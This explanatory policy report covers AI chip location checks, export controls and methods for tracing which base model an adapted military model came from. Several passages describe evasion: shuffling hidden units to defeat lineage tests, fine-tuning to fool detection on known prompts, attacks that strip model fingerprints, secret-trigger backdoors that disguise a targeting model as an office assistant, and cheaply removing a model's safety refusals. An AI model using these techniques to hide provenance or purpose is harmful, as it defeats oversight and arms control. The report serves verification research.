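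The smuggler could leave another machine in Singapore to answer in the chip's place, so the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found this kind of check less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export control.

Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, compared signal timing with other ways of verifying a chip's location, including video inspections and inventory software. According to Tavenner's interview with one of them, only signal timing and physical inspection met their standards for security and accuracy. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection. They still consider signal timing seriously limited. For example, a chip on a military network with no internet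 connection can't respond. The missing response might give investigators a lead, but broken and retired chips also stop responding.

The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Only Foster has described these conversations, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

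Another objection, raised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, is that the mechanism would create new weaknesses in the systems that rely on the chips. The danger depends on the design, because a function that only answers a signal gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that can switch the chip off. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and the system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would give the government more control over how the chips are used, but a flaw in the licensing system could disable legitimate data centres.

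The Chip Security Act is not yet law. A House committee approved it in March 2026, and Congress has been negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, whose final text is expected in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose "periodic" inspections instead of signal timing. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is sensible, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can temporarily return missing chips.

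The requirement would apply to chips exported after it takes effect, so it wouldn't cover most of the chips already smuggled. It also wouldn't detect misuse by remote customers. A chip in its approved data centre in Malaysia would pass every check even if a military contractor in another country were renting it.

### Which roles depend on scarce chips

A large language model that serves a whole army depends most on these chips. If another army used the 70-billion-parameter model to serve 1.7 million people, as many as use the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, it would need about 700 chips at the speed and daily use per person assumed earlier. At a tenth of that speed, which is more realistic, it would need about 7,000. Controls can make this much hardware expensive and slow to obtain, and may force a poorer army to use a smaller model or serve fewer people. But slightly more than 7,000 chips reportedly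 went to Russia through the Indian company, and China can obtain that many without smugglers.

Chip controls may have more effect on the models that armies can download in the future. Crawford cites a Reuters report from late November that the new limits on overseas computing could delay some Chinese model releases and lengthen the time between major updates. Chinese developers publish the strongest open models, so a delay in training them would also delay everyone who wants to repurpose them. However, a chip shortage may encourage developers to publish their models.

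Fine-tuning a model for a specialist task in one office, such as sorting intelligence reports, takes perhaps one chip for a day, and running it takes perhaps one or two chips. The builders can rent these chips or buy them second-hand. No current or proposed control is likely to stop them, and a control strict enough to cover such small-scale use would affect thousands of ordinary businesses.

A weapon's onboard model can run without data-centre chips and may not need them for training either. That leaves only the small computer in each drone or missile to control. Export controls on parts such as the Jetson have hindered Russia's supply but have not ended it.

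## Verifying where an adapted model came from and what it is used for

An army or a criminal group can adapt a released model on hardware that no control covers. Anyone who wants to enforce a licence, trace a weapon or hold a government to a promise would have to establish which model the adapted system came from, what it was adapted to do, and whether it is being used in a forbidden role.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Ukrainian investigators have a good idea what the Molniya drone's software was for, but they don't know which model it came from. Casper and colleagues note that developers have published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Proof that one of these models descends from Llama would not distinguish it from a law firm's version of Llama. Knowing which objects a detector recognises doesn't show who is using it or why.

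Public records of model lineage are poor. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but they can leave the field blank and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count that found more than 60 percent of the site's models named no parent. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can identify an exact copy, but *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) points out that the hash no longer matches after any change to the weights. Investigators therefore have to compare the models themselves.

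### Comparing two sets of weights

The clearest method comes from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Its null hypothesis, the assumption the test is designed to reject, is that two sets of weights are independent, meaning that each model's training began from its own randomly chosen weights.

A language model's layers contain thousands of hidden units, each of which combines some numbers and passes on the result. Because the starting weights are random, it is an accident which unit ends up in which position. Swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. Ordinary training also treats every position alike, so the swapped model was exactly as likely to emerge from training as the real one. To compare model A with model B, an examiner can therefore:

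1. measure how similar A's weights are to B's, position by position;
2. shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure the similarity again;
3. repeat the shuffle T times and count the shuffled copies, c, that are at least as similar to B as the real A is;
4. calculate the p-value, (c + 1) / (T + 1).

If the models are independent, A's real order tends to match B no better than a shuffled one, and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, its units are still in their original places, so every shuffle weakens the match. With 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100, the lowest possible.

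Zhu and colleagues also have a faster version of their test that can produce much smaller p-values. It pairs each unit in A with its closest counterpart in B and checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both. With five units, a random pairing would match every unit with the one in the same position one time in 120. A layer of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model has 11,008 units, so a nearly perfect match in order is overwhelming evidence of shared ancestry.

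The 21 models tested with this architecture form 210 pairs. Public documentation showed that 69 of the pairs were related, and the faster tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69. The examiner sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a p-value cutoff. A cutoff of 0.01, for example, will wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs. One of the derivatives, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, or 37.5 percent of the original amount. This exceeds the European Union's one-third threshold for modifiers, but the tests still linked Llemma to Llama 2.

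An owner who wants to hide a derivative's origin can shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no effort and makes the basic test useless. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that pairs the units twice, using two different sets of connections in the same layer. A shuffle moves both sets together, so the two pairings still agree if the models are related. This test has no mathematically guaranteed false-alarm rate, but its results on the 141 unrelated model pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. It also detected a derivative after the team had retrained one of its layers from scratch, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in a smaller model.

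### False matches in a large search

A test of whether one model was derived from another can work well on a single suspect but return mostly false matches in a large search. Suppose an investigator compares a base model with 100,000 unrelated models, and the test's 1 percent false-alarm rate produces 1,000 false matches. If the collection also contains 50 true derivatives and the test finds them all, fewer than 5 percent of the 1,050 matches are correct.

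A stricter p-value threshold of one in ten million would reduce the same search's false matches to 0.01 on average, and the faster tests can produce p-values small enough to meet it. Many other methods produce only a similarity score, and their designers choose a threshold by testing it on models whose history they know.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool looks for a model's parent, the model it was adapted from, by reading 100 to 300 megabytes of its weights instead of the whole file. This takes about two minutes for a model with seven billion parameters. In their benchmark, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 scored derivatives and made no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir interpret the perfect score as "no errors at this scale". The benchmark is too small to show that the tool would be reliable in a large search. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of 2.8 percent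 would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs, but at that rate a search of 100,000 models could produce 2,800 false matches.

They consider a false accusation worse than failing to detect a derivative model, partly because of a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it. A government accused of breaking a treaty would presumably deny it at least as firmly.

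### Merging, compression and distillation

Merging turns out to be fairly easy to trace, because most methods make each new weight roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights. If y is a sample of weights from the merged model, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the weights at the same positions in three suspected parents, then

y ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, where a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

and an examiner can calculate the proportions that fit best. For a model called Monarch-7B, whose creator had published the recipe as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The examiner has to guess the parents first, however. When the true parent is missing from the list, the calculation gives its share to more distant ancestors.

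*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), the newest broad comparison, tested six methods for detecting related models on seven model families, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. Two methods that compare weights never matched unrelated models, but missed 6 to 8 percent of the related pairs. Three methods that compare the models' internal activity found every related pair, but also matched at least 71 percent of the unrelated ones. Models trained on similar text apparently come to represent it in similar ways, whoever builds them.

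Tang and colleagues' method measures how much each layer changes the signal passing through it. It made no errors on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. A score of 0.5 or higher counts as a match, and derivatives averaged 0.9996 after fine-tuning, 0.91 after pruning (the removal of parts of the model), 0.88 after storage at lower precision and 0.81 after merging. The pairs came from only seven model families, so they are weaker evidence of how the method would perform in a large search than 770 independent pairs would be.

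The method also depends on secret test prompts. When an attacker fine-tuned a model to evade detection on prompts they knew, its score fell almost to −1, the lowest possible, but stayed above 0.5 on the examiner's secret prompts. Secrecy would be hard to maintain in an international inspection, because running the prompts on another army's computer reveals them to that army.

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because the student model never contained the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a distilled student as independent of its teacher. Their test could still identify the base model the student started from.

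### Tests that use only a model's answers

Often the examiner can't get the model's weights and can only send it questions. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the fact that language models memorize recent training examples better than early ones. The developer measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of the developer's training examples, then checks whether later examples tend to get higher probabilities. An unrelated model should not show this pattern, because developers usually shuffle their training data.

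They tested this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower. At that threshold, a search of 100,000 unrelated models would produce 0.001 false matches on average. The developer can also test text of unknown origin, such as a social media account's posts. A few hundred tokens may be enough if the developer repeats the last part of the original training several times with the data in a different order.

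Only someone with the original training order can use this method. If the Pentagon suspected that another army was running Qwen, it would need Alibaba's help to prove it this way.

Another method takes fewer resources and requires no training records. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives each model 250 short factual prompts and lists the 20 words or word fragments the model ranks as most likely to come next. It compares two lists by dividing the number of entries they share by the number of distinct entries across both. Two lists with 10 entries in common would score 10/30, or 0.33. The main version takes the lists from a late layer of the model, but using the five most likely words in the final output separates model families about as well.

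A model's answers are hard to use as proof of its origin. Fine-tuned models averaged 0.39 with their bases, while models that had learned from identical data but shared no weights averaged 0.48. For five models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1, the method ranked the true starting model first or second out of 33 candidates each time, but first only once. Wu and colleagues therefore use it to find possible matches for closer examination. The method works well on compressed models. A copy stored at eight bits per weight scored 0.92 with its original, and four-bit copies scored 0.82 to 0.85.

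### Marks planted before release

A developer can also mark a model before publishing it, usually by training it to give a particular odd answer to a secret trigger. *CTCC* (2025) describes a version in which the trigger depends on several turns of a conversation, which makes it harder to find by accident. If a suspect model gives that answer to the trigger, the developer has evidence of its origin without seeing the weights.

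Designers test whether these marks survive the changes that ordinary users make. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), for example, blends a marked model with an unmarked one in nine proportions and also tries fine-tuning, pruning and rephrased questions. It is harder to protect a mark from someone who wants to remove it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) developed attacks that a dishonest host could use, and completely bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. Distillation may also remove a mark unintentionally, because someone copying the model won't collect the odd answer if they never send the trigger. Nobody can add a mark to the copies of Llama or Qwen that people have already downloaded.

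| Method | What the examiner needs | Works after | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing hidden units (Zhu and colleagues) | Both models' weights | Long fine-tuning; pruning and shuffling, with the second test | Distillation |
| Sampling weights (Bin Adil and Aamir) | About 1 to 2 percent of the file | Fine-tuning, merging, most compression | Distillation; added or removed layers |
| Changes between layers (Tang and colleagues) | Access to the running model's interior | Fine-tuning, merging, compression | Prompts must stay secret |
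| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The suspect's answers and the developer's records | Fine-tuning, in most cases | Useless without the records |
| Likeliest words (Wu and colleagues) | Answers to 250 prompts | Compression | Confuses shared data with shared weights |
| Planted triggers | The secret trigger | Some ordinary changes | Dishonest hosts; models already released |

### Finding out what a model was adapted to do

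An examiner who knows an adapted model's parent can subtract the parent's weights from the adapted model's weights. The result is another large file of numbers, and somebody has to run the model to learn what the adaptation was for.

It is easiest to find out what an adapted model was trained to do when the model is an object detector, because detectors normally come with a list of the things they recognise. If the owner has replaced the names with numbers, an examiner can show the detector thousands of pictures and see which objects it detects. For a language model, the examiner can compare its test scores with those of the model it was adapted from. A large improvement on questions about artillery, with little change elsewhere, would suggest military training.

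A careful owner could hide an adapted model's purpose. Planted marks work because a model can behave normally until it receives a secret phrase, and an army could use the same technique to make a targeting model look like an ordinary office assistant. There may also be no adaptation to find, as in the South Korean bank attacks.

### What outsiders can see of military use

Foreign investigators rarely get to run a military model, so they have to look for other traces.

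Procurement notices are the most plentiful evidence, but they show what a unit wanted, not what it received or used. A government can hide its purchases by classifying the notices, buying through a civilian company or asking for "a language model" without naming one. Secrecy reduces the number of suppliers who can bid, which may be why so many notices are still public.

Papers and patents often name the base model, as the ChatBIT paper did, because readers expect a description of the method. But an army can require its researchers to get approval before publishing, and the publicity about ChatBIT has given armies a good reason to make them leave the name out.

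Captured equipment is the best evidence that a model was used in combat. Unless the owner has encrypted the weights, investigators can also test which model it was adapted from. But this evidence covers weapons better than office systems, because drones fall on enemy territory and headquarters servers are not normally captured.

Many military servers run on isolated networks, so outsiders never see the requests soldiers send to a model. Satellite images may show a data centre's buildings and cooling equipment, and trade records may show chip deliveries, but neither shows whether the hardware is running a military model or a weather forecast.

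People can still carry information out of an isolated network. An engineer who leaves the project could identify the model, explain its purpose and describe the orders for its use. No other single source is likely to provide all three. Documents and testimony need corroboration, since a rival government could forge a document or pay a witness. A leaked copy of the weights is stronger evidence, because independent experts can test it. Armies can reduce the risk of leaks by telling fewer people what a system is for, which should be easier in a drone workshop with six engineers than with a staff assistant that has a million users.

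### Declarations and inspections

Governments could instead agree to declare their military AI systems to each other, including the model each one came from and the tasks it performs. Inspectors would visit to check the declarations, and each government would keep records of how it used its computing power.

New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, gave every missile and heavy bomber its own identifier and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Missiles suit this system because they are large, they take a long time to build, and an extra one at a base shows that the declared total is wrong. An AI model has none of these properties, so deleting a copy in front of an inspector proves very little when another copy could be stored elsewhere.

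Suppose an army has 200 servers, 10 of which run a forbidden model. Inspectors who examine 20 servers at random have about a 66 percent chance of choosing at least one of the 10. Yearly inspections like this would make cheating very risky if the forbidden items were missiles. But a technician can replace a model in the time it takes the inspectors to walk from the gate, which reduces their chance of finding it to almost zero.

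Inspectors would also need extensive access. They would have to read the weights or run the model to check its declared lineage, and they would need its instructions, the software around it and probably its logs to check its purpose. Commanders would object because the logs contain records of real operations. The weights are sensitive too, because a rival with a copy of an army's vehicle detector could test camouflage patterns on it until it no longer recognised a tank.

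Some of this conflict may be avoidable. An army could give inspectors a hash of each declared model, which would let them confirm later, without reading the file, that it hadn't changed. A sealed computer could also compare the army's model with a public one and display only the result. Tang and colleagues need less than 0.3 megabytes to store a model's fingerprint, far too little to reconstruct the weights. But both sides would have to trust the sealed computer, and an army that retrains its detectors whenever the enemy changes its camouflage would have to submit new hashes each time. Neither method would help with a model that the army hadn't declared.

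Records of computation can't fill this gap either. A thousand chips running for a year provide 8.76 million chip-hours, and fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 29 chip-hours. Even records accurate to within 1 percent could leave enough chip-hours unexplained for about 3,000 such jobs. Good records might reveal the secret training of a leading model, which needs thousands of chips for months. Location checks could confirm that the declared chips were where they should be, but not what they were computing.

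Inspections between rival militaries would require each side to reveal a great deal in return for weak assurance about the other. Inspection is more realistic within one country or alliance, where a defence ministry can require contractors to give it access to weights, test results and logs before it pays them.

### The proposed identification standard

In a November 2026 report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee proposed a much simpler form of disclosure in a set of recommendations headed "Know What Is Running". The committees want an AI bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and a standard for recording where models come from, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The aim is to let buyers identify the model underneath a product, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber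 Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

Buyers can't always tell which model a product is built on. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Keeping track is difficult even inside a company. DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring US companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI.

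Lineage tests would be more useful if a standard required sellers to name the base model. At present, a seller who leaves that field blank makes no claim that a test could disprove, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool deliberately does not flag the omission. Under such a standard, a buyer with access to the weights could check the seller's answer in minutes, and a false answer could be grounds for a lawsuit.

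The name of the base model would still reveal little about repurposing. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' finding that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. The labels on both versions would name the same base model. A label also wouldn't show that a developer had distilled a model from somebody else's, unless the standard specifically required that disclosure.

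The standard would apply mainly to products on sale in the United States. An American hospital could learn from it that its chatbot runs on Qwen, and officials could use it to help enforce the committees' proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. It would do little to expose an army that downloads Qwen for its own use, because the army sells nothing and has no buyer to inform.
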